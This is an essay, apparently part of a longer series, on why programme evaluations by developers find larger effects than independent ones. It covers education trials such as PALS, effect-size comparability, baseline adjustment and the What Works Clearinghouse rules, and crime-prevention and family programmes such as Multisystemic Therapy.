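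Accounting for unevenness reduced the gap between the two kinds of test only from 0.14 to 0.12 SD, leaving roughly 85% of it. The test's reliability and the range of difficulty among its questions didn't help explain the rest.

This is partly because unevenness is a poor indicator of how closely a test follows the lessons. In the example of the 20 taught words, pupils might improve equally on every question because the programme taught every word equally well. The item-specific effects would then have an SD of zero, even though the effect would almost disappear on a general test. The SD would also be zero if the pupils' whole vocabulary had grown, so it cannot show whether the developer matched every question to the lessons.

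The comparison is also mostly between different trials, because few of the 32 supplied question-level answers for both kinds of test. Some trials used independent tests as well as their own, but question-level answers are available only for their own. Differences between the programmes may therefore contribute to the gap. Of the 19 independent outcomes, 12 come from two publications, one on Indian schools and one on an American kindergarten curriculum.

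The small reduction is also uncertain. The change was only 0.02, while the 95% interval for the gap ran from 0.08 to 0.22 before the adjustment and from 0.05 to 0.19 after it. When Gilbert and Soland also accounted for the subject of the test, the gap fell to 0.08 with a standard error of 0.05, and a range of two standard errors either side of that estimate includes zero. They read this as broadly the same result with less precision. That is reasonable given how many other studies have found the gap, but their data alone could not establish it.

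In an earlier version of the paper, Gilbert and Soland (2024) explained more of the gap. Using 45 effects from 30 trials, they found a gap of 0.24 SD, which fell to 0.15 after they adjusted for unevenness and for whether the gains were concentrated on easier or harder questions, an explained share of about 40%. For the 2026 version they dropped seven outcomes, mostly measures of attitudes and social development such as trust and saving habits, and added 16 others. The gap shrank, the explained share fell to about 15%, and the concentration of gains on easier or harder questions no longer mattered. The explained share is best treated as a rough guess, since it fell by more than half when the sample changed.

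### What a general test can miss

Developers can fairly reply that a general test may miss real learning. *The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes* (Rossiter, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a Center for Global Development study of reading programmes in poorer countries, gives the example of a child who learns 15 new letter sounds or begins to sound out simple words. This is a big step towards reading, but it may not raise the child's score on a test of how many words they can read aloud in a minute.

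Slavin and Madden accept a version of the argument. They imagine a researcher who has one group of biology classes repeat famous experiments, such as Pasteur's disproof of spontaneous generation, while another group does the usual laboratory work. A standard science test might not measure what the first group learned from the experiments. If those pupils do as well as the others on the standard test and better on a test about the experiments, she can argue that they gained something without falling behind in the rest of their science. But she can't use the second test to show that the experiments were worth teaching, because that depends on whether people value the knowledge, which a comparison with pupils who were never taught it can't settle.

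A test of the taught content is the right choice for a developer who wants to know whether the lessons work at all and which parts to fix. It also suits a researcher testing a theory of how children learn. Sims and colleagues note that trials usually rely on broad standardised tests because their designers hope to compare the cost-effectiveness of different programmes. A researcher without that aim has less need for a broad test. In both cases a poor result is especially informative, because there is little point in testing pupils' general vocabulary if they can't answer questions on the words they were taught.

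A head teacher who is choosing between two reading programmes and wants better readers needs to know their effects on an independent reading test, preferably one that neither programme was built around. If she has already decided to teach fractions and is comparing methods, a fairly narrow fractions test will do, provided both groups spent their lessons on fractions. If a programme teaches something earlier than usual, she should look for a later test, given after the comparison pupils have been taught it too. Kindergarten studies of letter and word sounds often follow the children into first and second grade because everyone has been taught to read by then, so any remaining advantage is more than a head start.

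### What one correct answer is worth

Even two tests of the same skill may not produce comparable effect sizes, because each effect is divided by the SD of that study's scores. Rossiter and colleagues found that on tests designed by researchers, one additional correct answer could be equivalent to between 0.08 and 0.80 SD. A reported effect of 0.40 SD could therefore mean an average gain of between half a question and five questions per pupil.

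Researcher-designed tests are the most common kind in the studies examined, and the hardest to compare because their questions differ from study to study. Even for reading speed, which has a common unit, the value of one more correct word per minute varied from 0.03 to 0.55 standard deviations.

Two programmes, one in Kenya and one in Uganda, trained and supported teachers of early reading. Both evaluations used the Early Grade Reading Assessment, a widely used set of short reading tasks. In Kenya, treated pupils read 45 words a minute after the programme and comparison pupils read 31. In Uganda, the gain was about 2 words a minute. But 96% of the Ugandan comparison pupils could not read a single word of the passage, so the standard deviation of their scores was only 4 words, against 29 in Kenya. Dividing each gain by the standard deviation for that country gives an effect size of about 0.5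 in both, although the Kenyan pupils gained about seven times as many words.

Differences like these can change which programme looks best. When Rossiter and colleagues ranked 85 results on reading speed, one from Yemen came fifth by effect size and 58th by the number of words gained. A developer could unintentionally get the same advantage by writing a test so hard that untreated pupils score close to zero.

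They recommend that researchers report the raw gain, and the spread of scores used to standardise it, alongside the effect size. Only 23% of the 171 peer-reviewed papers in their sample gave both raw and standardised effects. In the imaginary vocabulary programme, researchers would report that pupils knew four more of the 20 words they had been taught, which few head teachers would mistake for a general improvement in vocabulary.

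## Peer-assisted reading lessons and the changing comparison group

A study can use a fair test and still make an unfair comparison. If the comparison group starts out ahead of or behind the treated group, the study's estimate is wrong unless researchers correct for the difference. Comparison groups can also differ between two studies because ordinary lessons are better in one set of schools than in the other. Both estimates may then be right, but there is no reason to expect them to match, because one measures the programme's advantage over weak teaching and the other measures its advantage over good teaching.

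### When ordinary lessons get better

In Peer-Assisted Learning Strategies (PALS), pupils practise reading or maths in pairs, usually a stronger pupil with a weaker one. The kindergarten reading version, for five-year-olds, comes with 70 lesson sheets, according to the What Works Clearinghouse. Blueprints, a register of tested programmes, lists the Fuchs Research Group at Vanderbilt University as the contact for PALS.

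In *Evidence-Based Practices in a Changing World*, Lemons, Fuchs, Gilbert and Fuchs (2014) reviewed a series of kindergarten PALS trials. Pupils in the comparison classrooms improved a great deal over the years, and the programme's measured benefit shrank as they caught up. The programme's own team ran trials in this series, so a change of evaluator can't explain the shrinkage.

This explanation is convenient for the developers because it accounts for a smaller effect without faulting the programme. Readers can check whether it is true from the raw scores. In the invented figures below, each score is the number of letter sounds a child can name in a minute, and the SD is 15 throughout.

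| | PALS pupils | Comparison pupils | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 36 | 24 | 0.80 |
| Repeat, with better ordinary lessons | 36 | 31 | 0.33 |
| Repeat, with badly delivered PALS lessons | 29 | 24 | 0.33 |

The effect shrinks by 58% in both repeats. In one, ordinary lessons have improved, so the comparison pupils have nearly caught up with the PALS pupils, who do as well as ever. In the other, the PALS pupils learn less because their lessons are badly delivered, while the comparison pupils do the same as before. A meta-analyst who had only the effect sizes could not tell which of these had happened.

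The first kind of shrinkage still matters to a school. If its own lessons are as good as those in the later comparison classrooms, it can expect PALS to add about 0.33, not the 0.80 that was correct at the time of the original estimate.

PALS pupils also have ordinary lessons. If improvements in those lessons had added seven sounds and PALS had still added 12, the PALS pupils would have reached 43. Their score stayed at 36, which suggests that PALS and the new lessons teach much the same thing, or that the test can't measure much more progress.

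American kindergartens had a reason to change their teaching from 2002, when a federal program called Reading First began paying for lessons in letter sounds in the early school years. Jacob also warns that a study can change what the comparison group gets. For instance, a comparison teacher who knows that a letter-sound test is coming may spend more time on letter sounds.

PALS trials probably varied in more than the quality of comparison teaching. Stein, Berends and colleagues (2008), who included Douglas and Lynn Fuchs, ran a large randomised trial of the kindergarten version over two years at three sites to test whether more on-site help for teachers improved pupils' results. The What Works Clearinghouse, in its *WWC review of this study* (2012), gave the trial its highest research rating and recorded a significant benefit for how quickly pupils named letter sounds. The comparison teachers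 taught as usual, with no extra training.

But when researchers tried the programme in several districts, they found larger effects in the Tennessee district where it began than in a Texas district. McMaster and Fuchs (2011) suggested that Tennessee had more experience and resources, while many Texas teachers ran out of time for the full set of lessons because of testing and other demands. If comparison teachers in Tennessee had picked up the methods from years of nearby trials, we would expect smaller effects there. So weaker delivery can reduce an effect even when the developer's team stays involved, and a decline across a series of trials may come from both weaker delivery and better comparison teaching.

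Comparison pupils sometimes get help very similar to the treatment. *A Comparison of Responsive Interventions on Kindergarteners' Early Reading Achievement* reports a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 90 children at risk of reading difficulties to one of two kinds of extra help. Some used Early Reading Intervention, a commercial programme, which teachers adjusted in response to the children's progress. The others had whatever extra reading help their school normally gave. Both groups worked in small groups for 30 minutes a day over about 100 sessions, and the researchers found no significant differences between them.

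The comparison children in that trial had about 50 hours of small-group teaching, so the result provides very little evidence about whether the commercial programme is better than no extra help. It also isn't strong evidence that the two kinds of help are equally good. With about 45 children in each group, an unadjusted 95% confidence interval would extend roughly 0.4 SD either side of the estimate, so the trial could easily have missed a worthwhile advantage.

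All this bears on the gap that Wolf and colleagues measured. If ordinary teaching improved between a developer's study and a later independent one, the second effect would be smaller whoever ran the study. (Drug companies also have some choice over the rival treatment in a trial, and AI developers over which older model to compare a new one with.)

### A head start for one group

Now take a single study in which pupils at one school use a reading programme and pupils at another do not. On a reading test at the start, the treated pupils are 0.25 SD ahead. The correlation between the first test and the last is 0.7. A correlation describes how closely two sets of scores go together, with 0 meaning no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. When both tests are in SD units, it also gives the expected carry-over: a pupil who starts one SD above average will, on average, finish 0.7 SD above average.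 Even if the programme teaches nothing, the treated group should finish ahead by

0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175 SD

That is larger than the median effect of 0.10 that Sims and colleagues cite for broad tests, so a mediocre programme could look good just because it went to the better readers.

Statistical adjustment tries to remove the head start. The usual method, regression, looks at pupils within each group to see how strongly the first score predicts the last, and then subtracts the expected carry-over:

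adjusted effect = final gap − (slope × starting gap)

The slope is the number of extra points on the final test associated with each extra point on the first. If the treated group finishes 0.275 SD ahead, the adjusted effect is 0.275 − 0.175, or 0.10 SD.

This removes the whole bias only if the first test is perfectly reliable. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between pupils rather than from lucky guesses and bad mornings. Suppose real reading ability and final test scores each have an SD of 10 points, and the treated group starts 2.5 points ahead in real ability. Each point of real ability at the start adds 0.7 points to the final score, so the head start adds 1.75 points.

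But if the first test has a reliability of 0.8, each point on it predicts only 0.56 of a point at the end (0.8 × 0.7), because some of the difference between any two pupils' scores is luck, which doesn't carry over. In a large group, good and bad luck mostly cancel out, so the group averages are still about 2.5 points apart. Regression subtracts 2.5 × 0.56, or 1.4 points, which leaves 0.35 of a point. This is a false effect of 0.035 SD, a fifth of the original bias. In this simple case, the share that remains is one minus the reliability.

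The bias can also make the programme look less effective than it is. If the treated pupils start 0.25 SD behind, which is quite likely when a school gives a programme to its struggling readers, an unadjusted comparison understates the benefit by 0.175 SD. Adjusting with the same unreliable test still understates it by 0.035 SD.

Some researchers compare the two groups' gains instead. This subtracts the whole starting gap of 0.25, although only 0.175 of it would have carried over, so a programme with no effect appears harmful, with an effect of −0.075. But if the treated pupils' lead would have lasted in full, perhaps because they get more help at home every year, the comparison of gains is correct and regression leaves a false benefit of 0.075. Researchers can't tell from two tests alone which method is right. They need earlier scores or knowledge of how pupils came to be in each group.

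Comparing gains can also make a programme look more effective than it is. Schools often offer extra help to children who did badly on a test, and some of those children just had a bad day and will do better next time with or without help. If the comparison children were not unlucky in the same way, this recovery will look like an effect of the programme.

### The 0.25 limit and a developer's objection

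The What Works Clearinghouse checks the gap between the treatment and comparison groups' starting scores. A gap of up to 0.05 SD passes without adjustment. If the gap is between 0.05 and 0.25 SD, the researchers must adjust for it. If it is above 0.25 SD, the study fails the check.

This standard applies to all studies without random assignment, and to randomised trials in which the assignment was compromised or many pupils dropped out. For some trials with many dropouts, adjusting for starting scores is enough, however far apart the groups started. Sound randomised trials with few dropouts are exempt.

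The Clearinghouse also requires the first test to be reliable enough and to cover the same content as the final test, or broader content. An algebra test can't be the first test in a study of general maths, for example, though the reverse is allowed. Researchers who compare simple gains must use two tests that share a scale and have a correlation of at least 0.60. Even at 0.60, a starting gap of 0.25 would distort a comparison of gains by 0.10 if the gap shrinks as the correlation predicts.

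Even the lower threshold is fairly lenient. With a correlation of 0.7, an unadjusted gap of 0.05 creates a false effect of 0.035, slightly more than the precision-weighted average of 0.03 in the English trials. A false effect of that size hardly matters for a programme with an effect of 0.50, but it does matter for the small effects that large independent trials usually find.

The National Institute for Direct Instruction thinks the rule is too strict. Stockard (2014), then the institute's director of research, made the objection in *What is a Valid Scientific Study?* The institute has a stake in the matter because it supports Direct Instruction, a family of teaching programmes that includes Reading Mastery. In November 2013, the Clearinghouse had reported that no study of Reading Mastery for beginning readers met its standards.

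Stockard's first complaint is that groups can fail by chance. This is true, and it happens more often than one might think. If a lottery puts 36 pupils in each group, their averages on a single test will differ by more than 0.25 SD about 29% of the time. With 64 in each group, the figure is 16%. More tests mean more chances to fail: with three unrelated tests and 36 pupils in each group, at least one gap would be too large 64% of the time. (Real reading tests are correlated, so the true figure would be lower.)

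According to Stockard, the Clearinghouse had used the limit to discard studies with random assignment. Sound randomised trials are now exempt, which resolves much of this complaint. The calculation also matters less for studies without random assignment, because researchers can often choose comparison pupils with matching starting scores.

The rule also applies regardless of the size of the effect. Stockard imagines a treated group that starts 0.30 SD behind and then gains 0.89, the average that Hattie reported for Direct Instruction reading programmes. The group would finish 0.59 ahead, but the Clearinghouse would reject the study. This is a good point, because starting behind can't easily explain why a group finished ahead. The 0.59 may even be too low. With a correlation of 0.7 between pretest and post-test, the gap of 0.30 would have shrunk to 0.21 without any programme, so the group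 should finish 0.68 ahead.

Still, a large starting gap can indicate other differences between the groups. The treated pupils may also have had a second teacher, or the school may have picked them because of one bad test. A limit that ignores the direction of the gap is crude, but reviewers who made exceptions for impressive results would apply weaker standards to the largest effects.

Stockard also looked for the source of the 0.25 limit. The Clearinghouse had cited a 2007 article by Ho and colleagues, which mentions the figure in one sentence of a footnote and cites a 1968 paper by Cochran. Stockard found no defence of the limit in either. The limit seems to be a convention, since the bias grows steadily with the starting gap and doesn't jump at 0.25. But that doesn't justify a higher limit, and the calculations above could as easily support a lower one.

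Stockard's other evidence comes from 37 studies of Reading Mastery that the Clearinghouse had excluded. Their average effect was more than twice the usual benchmark for educational importance. For any given Clearinghouse rule, the studies that broke it had average effects no larger or smaller than the studies that followed it, which is some reassurance that breaking a single rule did not distort the results. But all 37 had broken at least one rule, so Stockard could not compare them with studies that met every rule. Cheung and Slavin, who had a much larger collection of studies, did find bigger effects in those without random assignment.

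### Before calling a repeat a failure

A smaller effect in a second study counts against a programme only if the comparison groups were doing roughly the same thing in both studies. IES, the research arm of the US Department of Education, requires researchers to document what the comparison group received and in what context, and to measure the "treatment contrast", which is how far the two groups' experiences differed. The paper by Lemons and colleagues is on the accompanying reading list.

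Suppose PALS pupils spend 80 minutes a week on letter sounds in each of two trials. The comparison pupils spend 20 minutes in the first trial and 60 in the second, so the contrast between the groups falls from 60 minutes to 20. If the effect also falls by two thirds, from 0.60 to 0.20, each extra minute has the same effect as before. Minutes are a rough measure, since a good teacher can do more in 20 minutes than a poor one in an hour, but they are much more informative than "business as usual", which is the only description of the comparison teaching in many reports.

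Researchers replicating a study should therefore report both groups' starting scores, final averages and SDs, along with the effect size. They should also report which reading programmes the comparison classrooms used, how many minutes those classrooms spent on the skills in question, how large the teaching groups were, and what training the teachers had. Jacob also recommends checking whether any of this changed during the study. The new figures can be compared with the original ones only if the original study recorded the same information.

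Jacob would reserve "null result" for a small estimate whose confidence interval excludes any worthwhile effect. Cost also matters, since a head teacher may welcome a cheap programme that does no better than the expensive one the comparison schools already use.

Jacob also suggests that researchers consider choosing schools where the program will contrast strongly with existing teaching, which is sensible if they want to find out whether an idea works at all. But a developer who recruits schools with little existing phonics teaching will get a larger effect than most buyers can expect, even with random assignment and a fair test.

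In *Replicating the impact of a supplemental beginning reading intervention*, Coyne and colleagues (2013) planned for this problem when they repeated a trial of Early Reading Intervention. They ran the new trial in another part of the country, where schools taught reading differently, and randomly assigned 48 classrooms containing 162 children at risk of reading difficulties. They planned to compare the treated children with both the untreated children and the treated children in the original trial. If treated children do equally well in both trials but the effect is smaller in the second, the likely reason is that the comparison group did better.

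*Immediate and Maintained Effects of Explicit and Contextualized Narrative and Expository Language*, a 2026 trial of small-group language lessons, describes its comparison group in the kind of detail a later team would need. The comparison children had their schools' normal teaching. All teachers in those schools were taking LETRS, a training course in the science of reading, and the schools were also using a commercial reading programme, which the paper names. If another team repeats the trial in schools that have neither and finds a smaller effect, it will be hard to attribute the difference to better teaching in the comparison group.

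## Crime prevention and family programmes run by their inventors

The effect of PALS shrank partly because ordinary lessons improved, but a programme's effect can also shrink because other people deliver it less well than its inventors did. Criminologists have argued for years about how often this happens. The inventors of crime prevention programmes often train the staff, supervise the treatment and evaluate the results. When their trials show bigger falls in crime than trials run by other people, the reason could be better delivery or an analysis that favours the programme.

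Petrosino and Soydan (2005) looked for this gap in 50 earlier meta-analyses and found 12 that had tested whether effects depended on the evaluator's influence over the treatment. In 11 of the 12, effects were larger when the evaluator was influential or involved, sometimes much larger. If influence made no difference and each meta-analysis was equally likely to find larger or smaller effects, at least 11 would show this pattern only about 0.3% of the time. But the 12 probably share many trials, so their results aren't independent.

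Petrosino and Soydan then did their own meta-analysis of 300 randomised trials of programmes meant to stop individuals from offending. Evaluators with a lot of influence over the treatment reported consistently and substantially larger effects than other evaluators. *In Support of Disciplined Passion* (Olds, 2009) summarises this as large effects on reoffending when developers ran the tests and no effect when independent evaluators repeated them.

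Since every trial used random assignment, non-equivalent comparison groups are unlikely to explain the difference, but the two sorts of evaluator may have tested different kinds of programme. Influence over the treatment also differs from a stake in the result. A university researcher who trains and supervises the staff has a lot of influence even if she has nothing to sell, and an outside evaluator hired by a company may have none. Wolf and colleagues, by contrast, counted any study that a developer had paid for.

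### Biased analysis or better delivery

Petrosino and Soydan discussed two explanations, which Manuel Eisner took up in a 2009 paper that started a long argument. One is the "cynical" view that developers bias their own evaluations, knowingly or not. Developers gain money, reputation or confidence in their ideas from a good result, and a trial leaves many decisions open, such as which outcomes to report and which participants to leave out. If they tend to make these decisions in their own favour, they will report effects that are too large, even if the programme works no better when they run it.

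On the "high fidelity" view, a programme's effect depends on how well people deliver it, and developers deliver it best because they know it best and can correct the staff. Their larger effects are then real, and an outsider who measured the same treatment would find them too. (AI developers may similarly get more out of their own models in a test than an outsider can.)

Suppose developers find an effect of 0.40 when they both deliver and analyse a programme, and outsiders find 0.20 when ordinary staff deliver it. The table shows the effects to expect in the other two arrangements.

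| Who delivers | Who analyses | If only the analysis is biased | If only the delivery is better | If each explains half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developer | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Developer | Outsider | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Ordinary staff | Developer | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Ordinary staff | Outsider | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Most published comparisons involve only the top and bottom rows, which are the same under every explanation. The middle rows differ. If better delivery fully explains the gap, the gap should disappear when an independent trial matches the developer's fidelity, and it should remain when an outsider analyses a trial that the developer delivered. If biased analysis fully explains the gap, it should disappear when an outsider analyses the data, however well the developer delivers the programme.

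Sherman and Strang (2009) raise two other possibilities in *Testing for Analysts’ Bias in Crime Prevention Experiments*. Developers may choose to work where they can already see that the local staff are competent, in which case their involvement is a result of good delivery rather than its cause. Independent evaluators may also be biased against a programme, perhaps because they expect a negative result to get more attention.

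Sherman and Strang see bias in the report on a 1970s experiment in Kansas City, where independent evaluators found that the amount of police patrol made no difference to crime. Robbery had changed substantially, but the experiment covered only 15 patrol areas, too few for the change to reach statistical significance. A later trial with 110 crime "hot spots" found that the amount of patrol did make a difference. Bias isn't needed to explain the first report, because mistaking a non-significant result for proof of no effect is a common error.

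The findings on policing also fit poorly with both of the main explanations. Across 42 evaluations of police strategies, effects were no larger where the researchers had helped to design the strategy, monitor it or solve problems in its delivery. Those researchers could have improved the delivery and presumably wanted their ideas to succeed, either of which should have produced larger effects.

### When better delivery makes things worse

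Eisner compared developers' trials with independent ones for four programmes and found much smaller effects in the independent trials. He did not claim that the four were typical. Olds re-examined the studies of three of the programmes and found a different problem in each.

Reconnecting Youth brings together teenagers at high risk of drug use. In the independent evaluation it increased harmful behaviour, and the harm grew as staff followed the design more closely, which is the opposite of what the high fidelity view predicts. The developers' original study had no random assignment, and teenagers refused to join the programme group much more often than they refused to join the comparison group. Those who agreed to join the programme were probably more willing to change, so it could look helpful without anyone distorting the data.

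Project ALERT, a drug prevention programme for schools, is better evidence for the importance of delivery. In the original trials, teachers gave the lessons, and fewer pupils started using cigarettes and marijuana. In the independent trial, outside adults gave the lessons, sometimes with teenage assistants, and the evaluators found no effect. They later reported that the lessons affected cigarette and marijuana use when the leaders were more conscientious, sociable and confident. This finding is plausible, and the evaluators had no reason to favour the programme. But they made it after finding no overall effect, and a search through leaders' characteristics can turn up something by chance.

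Olds read ten randomised trials of Triple P, a parenting skills programme, in which the developer was on the research team. The results were remarkably positive. But the reports did not make clear who had carried out the random assignment or whether the analysis included everyone assigned, so readers could not rule out biased analysis.

Olds also cites a review of more than 500 studies in which well-delivered programmes had effects two to three times as large as badly delivered ones. The effects of badly delivered programmes were therefore 50% to 67% smaller, a bigger gap than the 41% that Wolf and colleagues found in schools, so delivery could account for a gap as large as theirs. But nobody assigned good delivery at random. An organisation with able managers and keen staff will probably deliver a programme well, and its clients might have done better anyway.

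### Developers who found less than outsiders

Sherman and Strang offer their own work as a counterexample. They had designed or directed 12 randomised trials of restorative justice conferences, meetings in which offenders discuss the crime with the people it affected, usually including the victim. They analysed the four Canberra trials themselves and found an average effect of zero. In two of these trials, offenders assigned to a conference had almost 50% more convictions over the next two years than the comparison group; in the other two, they had 30% and 52% fewer.

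Independent researchers analysed the other eight trials and found that conferences reduced reconvictions by 0.19 SD, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.29. In the seven British trials, Sherman and Strang ran the programme while Joanna Shapland of Sheffield University led the evaluation, as in the second row of the table. In the eighth, in Indianapolis, Sherman helped set up the trial but had no further part in it. The effect was 0.20 in Indianapolis and averaged about 0.18 across the British trials, so the developers' continued involvement seems to have made little difference.

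The Canberra trials differed from the others not only in who analysed them but also in how they ran. The police leadership kept changing, and conferences generally replaced prosecution, whereas most of the later trials used them in addition to it. Arrests among Aboriginal offenders also rose steeply after conferences. Still, the case shows that developers can publish disappointing results and that an effect can still appear in an independent analysis.

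The evaluators' independence is also hard to judge. In Canberra, Sherman told the police that he was the independent evaluator, although he and Strang trained the whole department in the programme and later pressed officers to use it more. In Britain, he suggested that Shapland's team count reconvictions, because counting only the number of offenders reconvicted could hide a benefit. She added the analysis, which showed a significant fall of 27%. His reasoning was sound, but a developer had influenced the choice of outcome in an independent evaluation. Sherman and Strang point out that almost none of this history had appeared in any published report, so a meta-analyst could not have known about it.

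### The early trials of Multisystemic Therapy

The longest argument over fidelity concerns Multisystemic Therapy (MST), a treatment for teenagers with serious behaviour problems. Therapists visit the family at home and work on whatever seems to be sustaining the behaviour, such as weak parental supervision, delinquent friends or failure at school. Blueprints, the register that also lists PALS, gives MST its "Model Plus" rating and names Scott Henggeler as its developer and owner.

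*Efficacy of multisystemic therapy in youths aged 10–17*, a systematic review, describes two of the developers' early American trials of the therapy (MST) with violent and chronic young offenders. In the 1992 trial of 84 offenders, 80% of the MST group had avoided incarceration after 59 weeks, against 32% of the comparison group, and 58% had avoided arrest, against 38%. In a 1997 trial of 155, MST reduced days spent in custody by 47%. Rearrests fell by 26%, which the review describes as not clinically significant. Results were better where therapists had kept closely to the method.

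Curtis, Ronan and Borduin (2004) then combined the MST trials and found much larger effects where the developers supervised the therapists closely than under more ordinary conditions. Charles Borduin is one of MST's developers, so this was not a hostile review. *Mental Illness and Juvenile Offenders* reports the same pattern. The high fidelity view predicts this pattern, but the cynical view could also explain it, because developers who supervise the therapists closely usually have more control over the rest of the study too.

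The developers also had money at stake. Littell (2006) reports in *The Case for Multisystemic Therapy* that Henggeler and his associates directed and held shares in MST Services, the company with the exclusive licence to sell the programme. The company charged about $400 to $550 for each young person and served around 10,000 families a year, which implies an annual income of roughly $4 million to $5.5 million. The developers had also led the main federally funded trials of MST, and research grants for it had reached $35 million by 2003.

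Littell found that three papers on one of the developers' trials, in Missouri, gave different numbers of randomly assigned families: 210 in 1990, 200 in 1991 and 176 in 1995. The developers replied that the 24 families counted in 1991 but not in 1995 had refused treatment and were never randomly assigned. If so, leaving them out does no harm, but dropping them after assignment could bias the result in either direction. Readers can't check which happened, though the discrepancy doesn't show that anyone manipulated the result.

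### Ontario buys the programme

Ontario paid MST Services at least $250,000 for a licence, training and advice, and independent researchers ran a large randomised trial at four sites. After a year, 47% of the MST group had a new conviction, compared with 42% of the comparison group, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the 409 young people were split evenly between the groups, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 percentage points fewer convictions with MST to 15 points more, so a large benefit is unlikely.

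The developers answered that the site that apparently followed the method least had the worst results. Littell replied that reoffending among the comparison cases also varied between sites. If 50% of MST cases reoffend in one town and 30% in another, and the comparison cases reoffend at the same two rates, MST has made no difference in either town, even though the second town's therapists appear to have done better. In Ontario, no site had a significant difference between the MST and comparison groups on any outcome.

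They also argued that the programme improved as it became established, citing better results for the second 50 MST cases than for the first 50. Littell points out that the next 50 did about as badly as the first 50. The earliest MST cases also had more previous arrests than the comparison cases, but this imbalance disappeared as the trial grew.

A proper test of the high fidelity view needs a good measure of fidelity, and the developers' measure is open to doubt. Caregivers fill in a questionnaire with statements such as "The sessions were lively and energetic". Littell objects that this could describe any good therapy. She knew of no study that had tested whether the questionnaire could distinguish MST from another treatment, and its scores did not predict outcomes in Ontario.

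Nuntavisit and Porter (2025), who both work for a multisystemic therapy (MST) service in Western Australia, say in *The Influence of Therapist Adherence on Multisystemic Therapy Treatment Outcome for Adolescents* that several randomised trials have confirmed that high adherence scores predict less antisocial behaviour. But a mother whose son has stopped getting arrested, for whatever reason, is likely to remember the sessions as lively and productive, and to score them accordingly. Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because it determines which families get MST, not which get a good therapist. Independent observers who rated recordings of the sessions without knowing how each family fared would provide much better evidence.

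Even if poor delivery explains the Ontario result, the result is still relevant to anyone thinking of buying the same package, because the province had paid for the developers' training and advice.

### Twenty-three trials and an empty cell

An early review by Littell, Campbell and colleagues, *Multisystemic Therapy for social, emotional, and behavioral problems in youth aged 10-17*, found no significant advantage for multisystemic therapy (MST) over usual services in its most rigorous analysis, which kept all participants in the groups to which they were randomly assigned. Less rigorous studies tended to favour MST, but the combined result was not significant. The reviewers called the evidence inconclusive and found no sign of harm.

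By the time Littell, Pigott and colleagues (2021) published an update under almost the same title, there were 23 trials with 3,987 families.

| | United States | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' trials | 13 | 0 |
| Independent trials | 3 | 7 |

American trials found that MST reduced placements away from home, such as custody or residential care, a year after random assignment. The odds ratio was 0.52 (95% interval 0.32 to 0.84). If 30% of the comparison group were placed away from home, about 18% of the MST group would be, with an interval from about 12% to 26%. Trials in other countries found no reduction in placements, arrests or convictions.

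The developers have run their trials only in the United States, so comparing all their trials with all the independent ones largely means comparing the United States with Canada and Europe. Only the three independent American trials can help to separate the effect of the evaluator from that of the country. According to the Campbell Collaboration, which published the review, the results vary more closely with the country than with the evaluator's independence or the quality of the trial.

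One reason may be that young American offenders outside the programme got little contact and few services, while other rich countries routinely offered families more help. More of the American comparison group were later arrested or sent into placement than in the comparison groups of the independent trials abroad. As with PALS, this difference in comparison groups could by itself make the programme look less effective.

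The large English trial, Systemic Therapy for At Risk Teens (START), tested MST against this stronger kind of usual care. Its protocol, *Evaluation of multisystemic therapy pilot services*, had questioned how far the good American results would carry over to Britain. According to *Predicting criminal offence in adolescents who exhibit antisocial behaviour*, which reuses the trial's data, researchers at nine centres assigned 342 young people to MST followed by usual care and 342 to usual care alone. They chose the sample size to give an 86% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in placements, but after 18 months MST had not reduced them.

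A smaller London trial had looked more promising. *Economic Evaluation of Multisystemic Therapy for Young People at Risk* (Cary, Butler and colleagues, 2013) reports that offending fell in both groups, but further with MST. The crimes of the MST group cost £9,425 per person over 18 months, against £11,715 for the others. With only 108 participants, a difference of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.456). A Norwegian trial is a clearer exception to the pattern abroad. *Evidence-based long term interventions targeting acute mental health presentations* reports that about 72% of the young people who received MST were living at home or under supervision at follow-up, against 52% of those who had regular child welfare services, though the follow-up was only about six months after the start.

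The 2021 review also gives the cynical view some support. Littell and colleagues judged that 52% of the trials had a high risk of bias from selective reporting of outcomes, and 43% from systematically leaving out cases. Only one trial was registered in advance and reported every planned outcome in full. The American trials led by developers had higher risks of bias than the others. But if selective reporting had produced the benefit, better studies should find smaller effects. *Case management interventions seeking to counter radicalisation to violence* reports that a meta-analysis of 22 MST studies by van der Stouwe and colleagues found larger effects on delinquency in the better studies.

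Reviewers who include only strong trials still get mixed results. Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Multisystemic Therapy (MST)* (2020) includes seven trials from the United States, Britain, Canada and Sweden. Three found large reductions in crime over periods of two to 22 years, and four did not. Functional Family Therapy is a shorter programme with a similar reputation. In *Functional Family Therapy for families of youth (age 11–18) with behaviour problems* (2023), Littell, Pigott and colleagues found that it had neither consistent benefits nor consistent harms.

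We can't tell from the MST trials how much of the gap comes from delivery and how much from analysis. Both probably contribute, since closer supervision is associated with larger effects and the developers' trials have more weaknesses that could inflate a result. Differences in the usual services that comparison groups receive may matter more than either. A trial could separate these causes by randomly assigning sites in one country to the developers' supervision or to ordinary supervision, with a comparison group at every site and an outside team analysing all the data.

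### What a buyer should expect

A local authority can plan without waiting for that trial. In the bottom row of the table, where ordinary staff deliver the programme and an outsider measures the result, the effect is 0.20 whether the developer's advantage came from biased analysis, better delivery or both. An authority that can't reproduce the developer's training and supervision should plan on this smaller effect. One that can might hope for more, but only to the extent that better delivery caused the gap.

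Olds, who developed the Nurse–Family Partnership, a programme of home visits to low-income mothers, argues that an independent trial can come too early. A bad result might end a programme that its developers could still have improved, and outsiders would have to relearn much of what the developers know. His own team ran three American trials over more than two decades, and he recommends an independent randomised trial before any other country adopts the programme widely. His argument is a good one for programmes still at the pilot stage, but by 2009 his was operating in 350 American counties, which needed to know how well it worked when their own nurses delivered it.

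Official ratings rarely show buyers this distinction. The Prevention Services Clearinghouse's *Multisystemic Therapy* (MST) page, from a US federal review of family services, gives an average effect on placements of 0.24 from three studies. Of the five findings behind that average, two favour MST and three show no effect. An American county where young offenders otherwise get very little help has some reason to expect a benefit. If it sends 100 families to MST and 30 of the young people would otherwise have gone into placement, the American trials suggest a reduction of about 12 placements, or less if the county can't match the supervision in those trials. An English authority with similar families should budget for no reduction.
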